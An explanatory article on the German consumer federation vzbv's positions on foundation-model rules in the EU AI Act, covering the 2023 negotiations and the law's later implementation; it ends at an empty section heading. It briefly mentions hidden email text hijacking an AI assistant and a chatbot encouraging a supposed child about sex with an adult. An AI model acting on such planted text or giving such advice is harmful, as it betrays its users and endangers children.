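# The German consumer federation vzbv on foundation models and AI chatbots

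## What vzbv is and how it first responded to ChatGPT

The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv) is Germany's national federation of consumer organisations. It lobbies the German government and EU institutions, and it takes companies to court. Most of its work concerns household matters such as energy bills, food prices and phone contracts. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, vzbv pressed the EU to put binding duties on the companies that build the AI models behind chatbots. It later went to court over the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat.

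vzbv's full members are organisations rather than individual consumers. Its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*, lists the 16 German states' consumer centres (Verbraucherzentralen) and 29 associations, including the tenants' association, an association of property owners, the Catholic charity Caritas and the digital-rights group Digitalcourage. About 2,000 staff at the consumer centres advise people face to face at some 200 offices. vzbv analyses the complaints the centres receive, about 278,000 in 2023, and represents consumers in Berlin and Brussels. Ramona Pop, its executive director in 2023, spoke for it on ChatGPT.

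Almost all of vzbv's funding is public. Its core budget was €25.1 million in 2023, of which €24.6 million came from the federal ministry then responsible for consumer protection. Membership fees brought in less than €26,000. A further €32.8 million paid for projects, mostly energy advice. vzbv therefore depends on the government it lobbies, and in late 2023 the two took opposing positions on foundation models.

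vzbv lobbies through position papers, press statements and seats on dozens of advisory bodies. In Brussels it also works through BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, where it has a seat on the board. Its interest in AI has lasted: in vzbv's *KI verbraucherfreundlich regulieren* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register that it updated in June 2026, it asks for a simple complaints system at the national AI supervisor and for an independent advisory board.

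vzbv can also send a company a formal warning and sue if the company does not comply. Since October 2023, German law has let consumer associations sue for money that goes directly to the affected customers. Previously, they could only get a court to establish that customers had a claim. vzbv brought its first representative action of this kind that November, against the telecoms company Vodafone, over a price rise of five euros a month. Such actions are meant for sums like this, which hardly anyone would go to court alone to recover.

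### Foundation models and the AI Act

A foundation model is a large model trained for no single purpose, usually on enormous amounts of text, images or other data. A language model learns to predict the next word, and one that does this well enough can continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a computer program or a letter. To make a chatbot, a company trains such a model further to reply in conversation, adds filters against unwanted content and provides a chat window. Other companies can build a search engine or a shopping assistant on the same model. The European Parliament used the term "foundation model" in 2023; the final law uses "general-purpose AI model".

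EU law distinguishes between the provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own business or service. When the payments company Klarna announced that it would use ChatGPT to recommend products to shoppers, OpenAI was the provider of the underlying technology and Klarna the deployer. One company can be both, and often more than two companies are involved. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (2023), a report on the harms of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video), describes a chain of five actors: whoever assembles the training data, the developer of the basic model, a second developer who adapts it, the deployer and the end user. The first developer may never see how others use the model, and the deployer may not know what data went into it. As a result, nobody may be able to tell a shopper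 why Klarna's assistant recommended one coffee machine over another.

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, started from a different picture. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by what people use them for:

- A few practices are banned outright, such as unjustified social scoring, where a system rates people on their conduct or character.
- High-risk systems may go on the market, but under strict requirements. An annex lists the uses that count, among them judging whether someone is creditworthy.
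- Some systems carry mainly a duty of transparency. Ars Electronica's *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, a short guide from an Austrian arts and technology institute, puts chatbots here.
- The law leaves everything else largely alone.

This works well enough for a credit-scoring program, whose purpose is clear before anyone uses it, but a language model has no such purpose. As a chatbot, it would need little more than a notice telling people that they are talking to a machine. If a bank used the same model to sort loan applicants, the bank's system would be high-risk, but any bias or error in it might have come from the model, and the bank would struggle to find it, let alone fix it. The Norwegian Consumer Council considered it extremely difficult or even impossible for developers to foresee everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. That is a reason for outside scrutiny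 before release, but it also means that nobody can fairly ask a developer to prevent every misuse.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release. Parliament had longer to react, and on 14 June 2023 it adopted a text with separate duties for providers of foundation models in a new Article 28b. The trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final wording, began at once.

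### vzbv's first statements

vzbv had taken a position on ChatGPT before Parliament voted. The fact-checking site Mimikama reposted the statement without a date, but in it vzbv still expected Parliament to agree its position by the beginning of June. Pop's remark that "Artificial intelligence is not always as intelligent as its name suggests" set the tone. Her main worry was that people would come to rely on chatbots for buying advice and get false or manipulative recommendations, product reviews and consumer information. She also asked for transparency, for independent scientists to have access to the systems, and for an enforceable right to have false statements corrected or deleted, for instance where a chatbot damages somebody's reputation.

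ChatGPT had already produced false claims that a mayor had served time in prison and that a professor was tied to a sexual harassment scandal. Such claims are harder to correct than a newspaper article or a search result, because a language model has no entry on the mayor to delete. It generates the sentence anew each time from patterns learned in training, so the next user may get a different one. A provider can block answers about a particular name, but this hides the error without removing it from the model. vzbv did not explain whether it would accept blocking as a correction or only removal from the model.

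In its second statement, issued after Parliament's vote, vzbv complained that systems such as ChatGPT enter the market without an independent impact assessment, government checks or any particular monitoring. It had made much the same complaint in the spring, but it now changed some of the remedies it proposed. It no longer called for correction and deletion, which are also absent from the longer paper it published in July. Instead, it called for a right to an explanation, so that people could ask, for example, which personal data a system had used, and a right for bodies such as vzbv to enforce the AI Act in court. It also wanted independent experts to carry out the risk assessments, and it called on the Council and the Commission to accept Parliament's rules for foundation models.

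These demands were closer to what Parliament had just voted for, which probably made them easier to win. But they would have helped the mayor less, because Parliament's right to an explanation applied to decisions involving high-risk systems, and an ordinary chat with ChatGPT would not normally count as such a decision.

### The harms, and the evidence for them

On 7 July 2023 vzbv set out its detailed position for the trilogue in *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023). The paper lists the harms of generative AI in one sentence: manipulation and emotional dependence, risks to safety, security vulnerabilities and fraud, deepfakes and disinformation, discrimination, and risks to privacy and data protection. A footnote cites the report *Ghost in the machine*, which covers these harms in detail.

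Advertising in a chatbot can be manipulative. Microsoft announced in March 2023 that it would put paid advertising into the chatbot in its search engine Bing, where users who expect a factual answer may not notice that part of it is an advertisement. A chatbot that writes like a person, with emojis and apparent feelings, can also manipulate customers by making them feel guilty about not buying something.

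That can easily lead to emotional dependence. The app Replika simulates a companion, often a romantic one. It professes love, seems sad when its user stays away, and sells extras, including a virtual marriage. After the Italian data protection authority objected to Replika's collection of children's data in February 2023, the company restricted the app, and some users were heartbroken at the change in their "partner". They already knew it was software, so a label would not have helped them much. Snapchat's chatbot My AI, over which vzbv later sued, raised safety concerns when it gave cheerful advice to a researcher who posed as a 13-year-old girl and asked about sex with a 31-year-old.

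Fraudsters gain a cheap way to imitate people. One reporter got past his own bank's voice check with a synthetic copy of his voice, and criminals have reportedly used the same method to pose as family members. Security holes can be just as damaging. A line of hidden text in an email may be enough to make an AI assistant that reads the message do something its owner never asked for.

Deepfakes, meaning synthetic images or recordings of real people, affect private individuals as well as celebrities. Anyone with a freely downloadable image model and some photographs of a colleague or former partner can produce sexual pictures of that person. Deepfakes can also spread disinformation, as when fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest went viral in 2023.

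Image generators discriminate when they present stereotypes as normal. They tended to produce pictures of manual labourers for the prompt "African workers" and of people in white-collar jobs for "European workers". The privacy problem starts earlier, when a developer collects pictures for training. Someone who posted a selfie years ago could not have foreseen that use and never agreed to it.

*Ghost in the machine* is a desk review that the Norwegian Consumer Council wrote between February and May 2023 from academic studies, press reports and regulators' cases, with no survey or experiment of its own. The strength of its evidence varies. The Replika case rests on a public authority's action, the bank's voice check on one journalist's test, and the calls from fake relatives on press reports. The figure from Europol, the EU's police agency, that about 90 per cent of online content might be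 AI-generated by 2026 was a forecast. The report shows that each kind of harm can happen, and that several had happened within months of ChatGPT's release. It does not show how many consumers each harm affected, so legislators cannot use it to decide which to tackle first.

In its report, the Norwegian Consumer Council thanks Miika Blinn of vzbv for contributing, alongside BEUC and several digital-rights experts, so vzbv was partly citing work it had helped with. vzbv's July paper contains no figures on generative AI from the complaints that German consumer centres collect, perhaps because there were few to report so early. The council deliberately left out hypothetical AI of human ability and warned that talk of a threat to humanity distracts from discrimination, privacy and fairness. vzbv's list of harms stays within the same limits.

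### The call for investigations in June 2023

The Norwegian Consumer Council published the report on 20 June 2023 together with a joint appeal, in which consumer groups asked their national authorities to investigate generative AI at once under existing data protection, product safety and consumer protection laws. BEUC's press release of 30 March, *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), had already called for an investigation, arguing that the AI Act would take years to come into effect and would leave consumers exposed in the meantime.

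BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) refers to 14 European countries and names organisations from 13 of them. The fourteenth is France, where the group UFC-Que Choisir supported the action with an article warning consumers. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that groups in 13 EU countries took part. The number is defensible, but three of the 13 countries, Iceland, North Macedonia and Norway, are outside the EU.

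vzbv was not one of the groups. Its name is missing from BEUC's list and also from the one in the Norwegian Consumer Council's *New report* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the launch. It had a looser connection through the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a network of European and American consumer groups to which it belongs and which did take part. TACD's *Generative AI threatens consumer rights* reports that members of the network also wrote to President Biden, asking him to see that existing American laws were enforced. In its own statements that summer vzbv put its weight on the law still under negotiation, where the duties of model providers were now on the table.

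## The July 2023 demands for binding duties on model providers

In its paper of 7 July 2023, vzbv recommended the Commission's, the Council's or Parliament's wording on each disputed point of the AI Act. For instance, it preferred the Commission's original text on which systems count as high-risk, because Parliament would have let providers exempt themselves if they judged that their system posed no significant risk. In the sixth and last section, on foundation models, it wanted Parliament's Article 28b with a few changes.

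### What Article 28b required

The full article is in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023). A provider would have had to comply with it before putting a foundation model on the market, whether it sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence.

The provider's main duty was to identify and reduce "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to show through testing and analysis that it had done so. It had to document any risks it could not reduce, but the article did not expressly forbid releasing the model with them. It also had a data governance duty to check its sources of training data for suitability and bias, and to counteract any bias it found.

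The model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity. Interpretability means roughly that people can understand why a model produces a given output, and corrigibility that they can correct the model. Parliament set no minimum scores. Providers were to follow the state of the art, technical standards and official guidance on benchmarks. This left the required levels largely undefined, especially for interpretability, since nobody in 2023 could fully explain why a large language model gave one answer rather than another.

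Providers also had to write documentation for the companies that build on their models, enter each model in an EU database and limit its energy use. Paragraph 4 further required providers of generative AI to make sure that people knew they were dealing with an AI system, train the model with adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. vzbv supported this paragraph because of the harms it had listed, such as manipulation and deepfakes.

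### Flaws in the model and risks in its use

vzbv did not want developers to answer for everything. Some risks, it argued, arise only when a deployer uses a model in a particular setting, and the deployer can deal with those best. Other risks lie in the model itself. If the model is flawed or biased, every application that companies build on it inherits the flaw, and the developer is often the only one who can do anything effective about it. The law should therefore place the duty for these general risks on the developer.

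Suppose a developer trains a language model on web pages in which certain foreign surnames often appear near words about debt and fraud, and the model picks up the association. A bank uses the model for a customer chatbot, which gives people with those surnames more warnings and asks them for more paperwork when they enquire about a loan. An insurer uses the same model to decide which household claims to check before paying, and the model selects claims from people with those surnames more often. Neither company caused the bias, and neither can see the training data. The bank's testers may notice the bias and tell the chatbot to ignore names, but this does not help the insurer's customers, and the bias may return through a street address or a turn of phrase. The developer can examine the data, retrain the model and supply both companies with a better version.

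Each company also has to manage risks of its own that the developer knows nothing about. The chatbot might recommend an overdraft to somebody already in debt, and the insurer has to decide whether to have an employee look at a claim before making the customer wait.

Rules that applied only to high-risk uses would probably have covered neither application. A chatbot that answers questions about loans does not decide who gets one, and Parliament's high-risk list included health and life insurance but not household claims. Article 28b would have applied to the model regardless of how the two companies used it.

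vzbv gave no documented case of a flaw passing from one model into several products, so its argument rests on how companies build these products. That is still a fairly strong basis. In a statement to the German parliament, Muller described a "homogeneity problem": if fewer and fewer models inform more and more decisions, their errors can spread through society. A prejudiced clerk affects the customers of one branch, while a prejudiced model affects those of every company that uses it. However, a duty on the developer does not guarantee a cure. Developers can reduce bias in a language model, but they cannot be sure of removing it, which is presumably why Parliament asked them to document what was left.

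### What a provider can foresee

vzbv thought that the words "reasonably foreseeable" kept providers' duty to deal with risks from becoming endless, even though people use language models for almost anything. It took these words to mean that providers need to consider only the most obvious and relevant risks, not every possible risk in every imaginable application. For example, they should make sure that a model like ChatGPT does not supply bomb-building plans or encourage somebody to commit suicide.

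A developer can work on both of these without knowing who will use the model, because nobody running a bank, an insurer or a homework app wants such output. Bias is harder, since whether a model should take account of a fact about a person can depend on the use.

In October, Bitkom (2023), the association of Germany's digital industry, mainly objected that nobody can properly assess a foundation model's risks without knowing its purpose, and that a provider who tries will do it much worse than the company that uses the model. For example, a developer could use the same model to detect skin cancer and to sort job applications. Skin colour is highly relevant to cancer risk but must play no part in hiring. Bitkom wanted the law to regulate concrete applications instead.

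The example shows that a developer cannot decide in advance whether a model should consider skin colour, but vzbv had left such decisions to the deployer. The developer can still check whether the training images include enough dark skin for the model to recognise a tumour on it, and warn the clinic if they do not. The clinic could hardly discover this from the finished model without extensive tests. Bitkom also wanted providers to pass on technical documentation and instructions, so the two sides were closer on this point than their conclusions suggest.

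Industry had a better case against the breadth of Article 28b. *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), a position paper from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, objected that the article required providers of foundation models to reduce risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment, which even providers of high-risk systems did not have to do. It is hard to say how a provider would test a language model for its effect on the rule of law. vzbv read "reasonably foreseeable" as covering only the most obvious risks, but the article did not set that limit, and a regulator could have been stricter. The list of foreseeable risks would also have grown over time, because a provider can hardly call a misuse unforeseeable once newspapers have reported it.

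CCIA Europe also wanted deployers to carry the duties on transparency and illegal content in paragraph 4. It argued that safeguards work best in the application, ChatGPT, rather than in the underlying model, GPT-3. This would change little for ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both. But any other company building on the model would have to develop its own safeguards against producing bomb-making plans, and some would do it badly. Filters in the application are still useful, and a company can change them faster than it can retrain a model. It is probably sensible to require safeguards in both the model and the application.

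### The changes vzbv wanted

Parliament defined a foundation model as one that is trained on "broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. vzbv wanted to delete the words about data because it found them unclear and thought future models might escape the definition by training on less data of higher quality. A developer could then sell a model as capable as its competitors' without having to meet any of the duties.

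Deleting the phrase would have based the definition on what a model can do, which is what matters to the people it affects. But "general" and "wide range" are hardly more precise than "broad", and a looser definition can cover harmless software. CCIA Europe complained that the Council's term, general-purpose AI, already covered simple models that recognise straight lines and basic shapes. Parliament had tried to avoid this with a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) that excluded models with a narrower set of uses. vzbv's proposal would not have changed that recital.

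The Council's draft contained what vzbv called a large loophole. Providers of general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes had to meet high-risk requirements that the Commission would adapt for them. Article 4c exempted providers that excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions. They had to make this exclusion "in good faith", and it did not count if they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. vzbv thought no provider could make such an exclusion in good faith.

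If that is right, the Council's own condition should have kept the exception from applying. But the condition would have been hard to enforce, because a provider could add a sentence to its instructions and go on selling, and an authority would then have to show that the provider had reason to expect misuse. Article 4c required providers to act once they learned of misuse, a safeguard vzbv did not mention, but by then a bank might have been turning down customers for months. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* also opposed letting developers give up responsibility through a "boilerplate legal disclaimer". Industry wanted to keep the exception, and CCIA Europe asked lawmakers to extend it to foundation models. In late September, according to Agence Europe (2023), about 15 trade associations asked that developers be able to prohibit high-risk uses or limit their liability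 for what third parties do.

vzbv recommended replacing the Council's rule with a provision from Parliament's text, under which whoever substantially modifies a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk would take on the duties of a high-risk provider. The bank would then have those duties, and the original developer would only have to give it documentation and technical help. CCIA Europe also liked this provision. The provision alone would not have made anyone repair a flawed model, so vzbv's solution depended on Article 28b, which CCIA Europe opposed.

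vzbv's remaining change concerned the outside experts who were to help find and reduce risks. It wanted the European authorities that would set benchmarks for foundation models to lay down criteria for independence as well, so that no expert had ties to the industry or a stake in the result. It did not say what the criteria should be. Parliament already had a model for them in its rules for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Their assessors could not have done other work for the provider in the 12 months before an assessment, and had to promise not to do any in the 12 months after it.

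The demand had two weaknesses. First, Parliament's text called for "appropriate methods such as" the involvement of independent experts, so their involvement was only an example, and a provider could have argued that its own staff were enough. vzbv nevertheless welcomed it as an obligation, and CCIA Europe attacked it as one, calling it "disproportionate and unworkable in practice". vzbv did not ask for firmer wording. Second, there were too few people to do the work. Parliament acknowledged in a recital that methods for outside audits were still under development and that the industry was working out its own tests. Many people who knew how to examine a large model had probably worked for a developer or taken money from one, so strict independence criteria would have left few candidates at first.

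### How BEUC's position differed

The umbrella group BEUC published its position for the trilogue, *AI and Generative AI*, on 25 July 2023, two and a half weeks after vzbv's paper. BEUC also preferred Parliament's approach on most points, including generative AI. Mangin reports in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations* that BEUC wanted deployers to monitor a system's effects on consumers for as long as it is in use. It also wanted companies to publish their risk assessments, with a short, plain-language version telling consumers which risks remain.

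BEUC was stricter than vzbv on one point. It wanted a system with a known risk to enter the market only if the company could mitigate that risk, whereas vzbv accepted Article 28b, which let a provider document risks it had failed to reduce. The wording of the definition and the criteria for experts seem to have been vzbv's own concerns, since neither appears in Mangin's summary or in BEUC's *AI Act* (2023), a 2 October letter to policymakers.

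### The burden on small developers

vzbv did not discuss what Article 28b would cost a small company, and by autumn this had become a central objection. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, warned of 24 October that new requirements would significantly raise operating costs and delay market entry. It was a response to a compromise from Spain, which then chaired the Council, with stricter duties for the most capable models and the most widely used systems.

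The worry is plausible, since a start-up has fewer people to spare for documentation than Microsoft or Google. But the statement contains no cost figures, and its signatories accepted quite a lot of regulation. They proposed that all foundation models be documented and undergo internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers who published their model and its risk analysis would have few further duties. Those who kept their models closed would need testing before release by outside testers vetted by the EU's planned AI Office, and independent audits afterwards. For closed models, the proposal required stricter outside scrutiny than the article vzbv was defending.

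Exempting developers would also have shifted the cost to the firms that use their models. A small firm that builds a product on somebody else's model would have had to look for flaws in it without access to the training data, and far more small firms use large models than train them. Parliament justified Article 28b partly by this lack of control and the resulting imbalance of power.

BEUC rejected any exemption by size. It wrote that consumers do not care whether a large or a small company harms them, and that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently. The day before the October trilogue, BEUC warned in its press release *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) that lawmakers might end up properly regulating only the systems of very large companies. Bitkom wanted to remove foundation models from the AI Act altogether. It welcomed a German government statement to that effect and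 a paper from France and four other member states.

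## The self-regulation plan of Germany, France and Italy, and the law that followed

In October 2023 a compromise on foundation models still looked possible. Parliament and Spain backed a tiered approach, in which "high-impact" models would undergo red-teaming before release and outside audits of the model and its training data afterwards. On 10 November the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models.

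Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), blamed the plan on pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, a German and a French developer of language models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also blamed domestic AI companies. Neither shows what the companies told the governments. Bareis's figure of €97 million a year for technology lobbying in Brussels covers the whole industry and dates from 2021. Aleph Alpha did not oppose every rule. It had signed the European AI Forum's proposal that autumn, which accepted outside testing for closed models.

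### What the three governments proposed

On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks lie in the application of AI rather than in the technology. They therefore proposed that the AI Act regulate applications and that a code of conduct based on G7 principles cover the models. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Table.Media, a German news service, reported that they meant it for an interim period and preferred it to untested legal norms.

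Under the code, each developer would publish a data sheet describing its model, the model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. Developers who broke the code would face no penalty at first, and sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches.

A bank choosing a model for its chatbot could have learned from such a data sheet, for example, that the model associated certain surnames with debt. But as Agence Europe describes the code, the developer would only have had to publish this finding. Article 28b would also have required the developer to counteract the bias.

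### Arguments for and against the plan

Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, defended the plan in *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), a statement Bitkom issued the day before the last round of talks. He said that mandatory self-regulation would still involve rules, in the form of standards written jointly by companies, researchers and civil society. These could be quite specific, for instance on technical documentation or safety, and could change with the technology, whereas he expected fixed rules in a law to be out of date soon.

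Wintergerst had a point about speed, since Parliament had to add an article on foundation models little more than two years after the Commission's proposal. But a law can set the duty and leave the technical details to a code, so his point is a better argument for having a code than for leaving the duty out of the law.

In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Wintergerst also objected that the tiered approach classified models by size, which does not measure risk. A small model that advises people on medicines may well do more harm than a large one that writes birthday poems. This was a reasonable criticism of the tiers, but it did not apply to Article 28b, which covered foundation models of every size.

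The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 mostly small AI companies, sided with the three governments in principle. It wanted the law to concentrate on high-risk applications, and it feared that European developers would face prohibitive costs or have to disclose trade secrets. But it also worried about its many members that build products on other companies' models. It warned that without proper documentation, such a firm has to pay for expensive safeguards and still carries a liability risk it cannot manage. The firm might then buy only from a developer rich enough to promise to cover the firm's legal costs, which would strengthen the largest companies. The association therefore asked for a defined list of minimum requirements for a defined set of developers.

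The DIHK, the national body of the German chambers of commerce, wanted neither to release model developers from all responsibility nor to overregulate them. It also opposed letting the G7 code replace important transparency requirements.

Parliament wanted the rules for foundation models in the law itself. On 15 November, three days before the joint paper, Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, said that leaving the rules to a future AI body and later implementing acts might break the deadlock, but that Parliament did not want this. Such acts would have come after the negotiations, when Parliament had less influence over them.

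The German data protection authorities also opposed their own government's plan. In a joint statement that Table.Media reported on 30 November, they objected to taking foundation models out of the AI Act and warned that the legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies. Bitkom also cited legal uncertainty in its argument, pointing to questions that the EU's data protection law had left open after five years. The authorities had the stronger case on this point, given the liability problem that the German AI Association described.

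Bareis went further and described the plan as lofty principles with no outside check and no sanctions. This was too harsh, because the paper provided for a European body and for sanctions after repeated breaches. Bareis made a stronger objection that the plan would shift the costs of compliance and liability from a few developers to thousands of companies and public agencies that use their models. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that an AI Act without foundation models would count as a "historic failure".

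### vzbv's position that autumn

vzbv does not seem to have taken a public position on the plan. No statement from November or December 2023 has come to light, though a short press release or newsletter item may exist. In its annual report for 2023, vzbv counts the AI Act among its digital team's main successes and regrets that gaps remain, for example in the protection against manipulation. The chapter mentions neither foundation models nor the three governments' paper. It is tempting to connect this silence with vzbv's federal funding, but in December vzbv was publicly pressing the same government to pay every citizen €139 in climate money.

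The plan would have removed Article 28b, which vzbv had backed in July. The federation could then have sued over breaches of the code only in limited cases. For instance, it could have sued a company that advertised that it followed the code but broke it, because EU law on unfair commercial practices can treat such advertising as misleading.

vzbv's July paper contains a warning that providers who assess themselves will play down the risks. It would have made a good argument against self-regulation, but vzbv was writing about providers who decide whether their own system counts as high-risk. Nothing shows that it used the argument against the November plan.

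### The December compromise

In November the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. The negotiators worked from this text. The last trilogue began on 6 December. The next day the law professor Philipp Hacker said at a Science Media Center (2023) briefing that the negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models and that the AI Act was in better shape than he had expected two days earlier. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement late on 8 December.

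Industry was divided over the deal. Bitkom (2023) complained that it went too far on generative AI and would burden European companies, while the German AI Association's *EU AI Act* (2023) welcomed it as a step towards legal certainty. BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* criticised the deal for not requiring independent third-party audits of the models behind systems such as ChatGPT.

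### The rules for general-purpose AI models

The final law, which entered into force in August 2024, puts some duties on almost every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 53, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
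- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Article 28b had no such exemption.

The documentation must describe, where applicable, how the provider looked for bias in its data, but Article 53 does not require the provider to correct any bias it finds. The bank and the insurer that use the same flawed model are more likely than before to learn about its weaknesses, but they still cannot count on the provider to fix it.

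Article 55 places further duties only on providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by red-teaming, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and partly by whether it can spread "at scale across the value chain". This definition resembles vzbv's argument about flaws that pass from a model into many products, but the Act applies it only to the most capable models.

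A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (a value adjusted in training) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. If the developer used half as many tokens of better quality, the model might be as capable, but it would fall well below the threshold.

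vzbv had worried about this very possibility when it criticised Parliament's definition. The Act has a partial remedy. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account such things as its test results and number of users, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. Conversely, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

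### The code of practice and its enforcement

The three governments got a code, but one backed by binding duties. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only models with systemic risk.

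Signing the code is voluntary. A provider that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55, while one that does not must show this another way. Meta declined to sign, but the law still applies to it. Under the November plan, the code would have replaced such duties.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office. Germany's AI supervisors have other tasks, as Hacker explained at a later Science Media Center briefing on the German implementing bill. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not have to wait for repeated breaches. By December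 2026 it had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how strictly it would use them.

### What became of vzbv's demands

| vzbv's demand in 2023 | Outcome | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for all providers of foundation models | Partly met | Article 53 for almost all providers; risk mitigation under Article 55 only for models with systemic risk |
| A definition that does not depend on the amount of data | Met | Article 3(63) |
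| Independent experts, with criteria for their independence | Partly met | Articles 68 and 92, for experts who work for the Commission |
| No escape by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions | Partly met | Article 25 |
| A right to complain | Met | Article 85 |
| A right to take a supervisory authority to court | Not met | No article of its own |
| A right to an explanation | Partly met | Article 86, for certain high-risk decisions |
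| Investigations where AI harms consumers | Partly met | Article 79, for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Representative actions | Met | Article 110 |

The definition still mentions large amounts of data, but only as an example of how a developer may train a model. The Act also sets the criterion for independent experts that vzbv had found lacking, by requiring members of the Commission's scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. The Commission can appoint such experts to evaluate a model. The Act places no general duty on providers to bring in outside evaluators, but the code of practice commits its signatories to outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

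As vzbv had recommended, Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a bank that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. But the original provider does not have to help the bank if that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The disclaimer that vzbv had called a loophole therefore still has an effect, though a smaller one, and it does not release the provider of the underlying model from Article 53.

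The right to an explanation in Article 86 is narrower than the one Parliament had proposed. People can ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. Parliament would also have let them ask about the input data, as vzbv had wanted. In *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a paper for the Commission, vzbv nevertheless points out that the right has an advantage over data protection law because it applies even if a human took part in the decision. The right does not cover ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

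vzbv's *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2025) concludes that the Act gives consumers few individual rights, namely to complain and to receive an explanation. Neither helps much against the provider of a model. Consumers complain to a national authority, but the Commission supervises the models, and only companies that build on the models have an express right under the Act to complain to the AI Office.

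Authorities' mandate to investigate risks to consumers depends on how they read the law. Parliament's text named consumer protection among the grounds for an investigation, but Article 79 does not. vzbv's *AI-Act Verbraucher:innen bei der Umsetzung berücksichtigen* (2024) argues that consumer rights are fundamental rights because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects them. If authorities accept this argument, they can investigate these risks, which would give vzbv most of what it wanted.

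In the same paper vzbv announced that it would use its new power to sue over breaches of the AI Act. German law still had to be amended. Miika Blinn, who had contributed to *Ghost in the machine*, told a committee of the German parliament in March 2026 that the AI Act was missing from the list of consumer laws in the German act on injunctions. *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (Blinn, 2026) proposed wording to add it. Even with that change, a case against a model provider would be difficult to prepare, because consumer groups never see most of the documentation, which goes to authorities and other companies.

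### What vzbv has asked of the Commission since 2025

vzbv's main concern since 2025 has been to keep the rules from becoming weaker. In October 2025, when the Commission was planning to simplify the EU's digital laws, vzbv asked it not to water down Articles 53 and 55, not to delay the AI Act and not to create exemptions for small and medium-sized companies. The size of a company, it argued, has no bearing on the risk to consumers.

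It defended the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models together, on the grounds that they ensure risk mitigation, data quality and fairness. This overstates the rules for most general-purpose models, since Article 53 requires little more than documentation and compliance with copyright law. vzbv did not also ask for the wider duties it had wanted in 2023, perhaps because it thought this hopeless while the Commission was looking for rules to cut.

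vzbv has also asked for some additions elsewhere in the Act. In Lobbyregister's *Die europäische KI-Verordnung soll verbraucherfreundlich gestaltet werden* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register that was still current in June 2026, it calls on the Commission to enforce the Act effectively and to update the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses regularly. In an email of July 2025, vzbv (2025) sent the German economics ministry examples for a Commission consultation, including systems already in use that the high-risk list covered poorly or not at all.

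In these requests, vzbv does not explain what effective enforcement would mean for a general-purpose model. It could, for example, have asked the AI Office to publish the results of its evaluations or to accept complaints from consumer associations. Either measure would have let vzbv learn more about the models than it now can under the AI Act.

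## Labels on AI content and the lawsuit over Snapchat's chatbot

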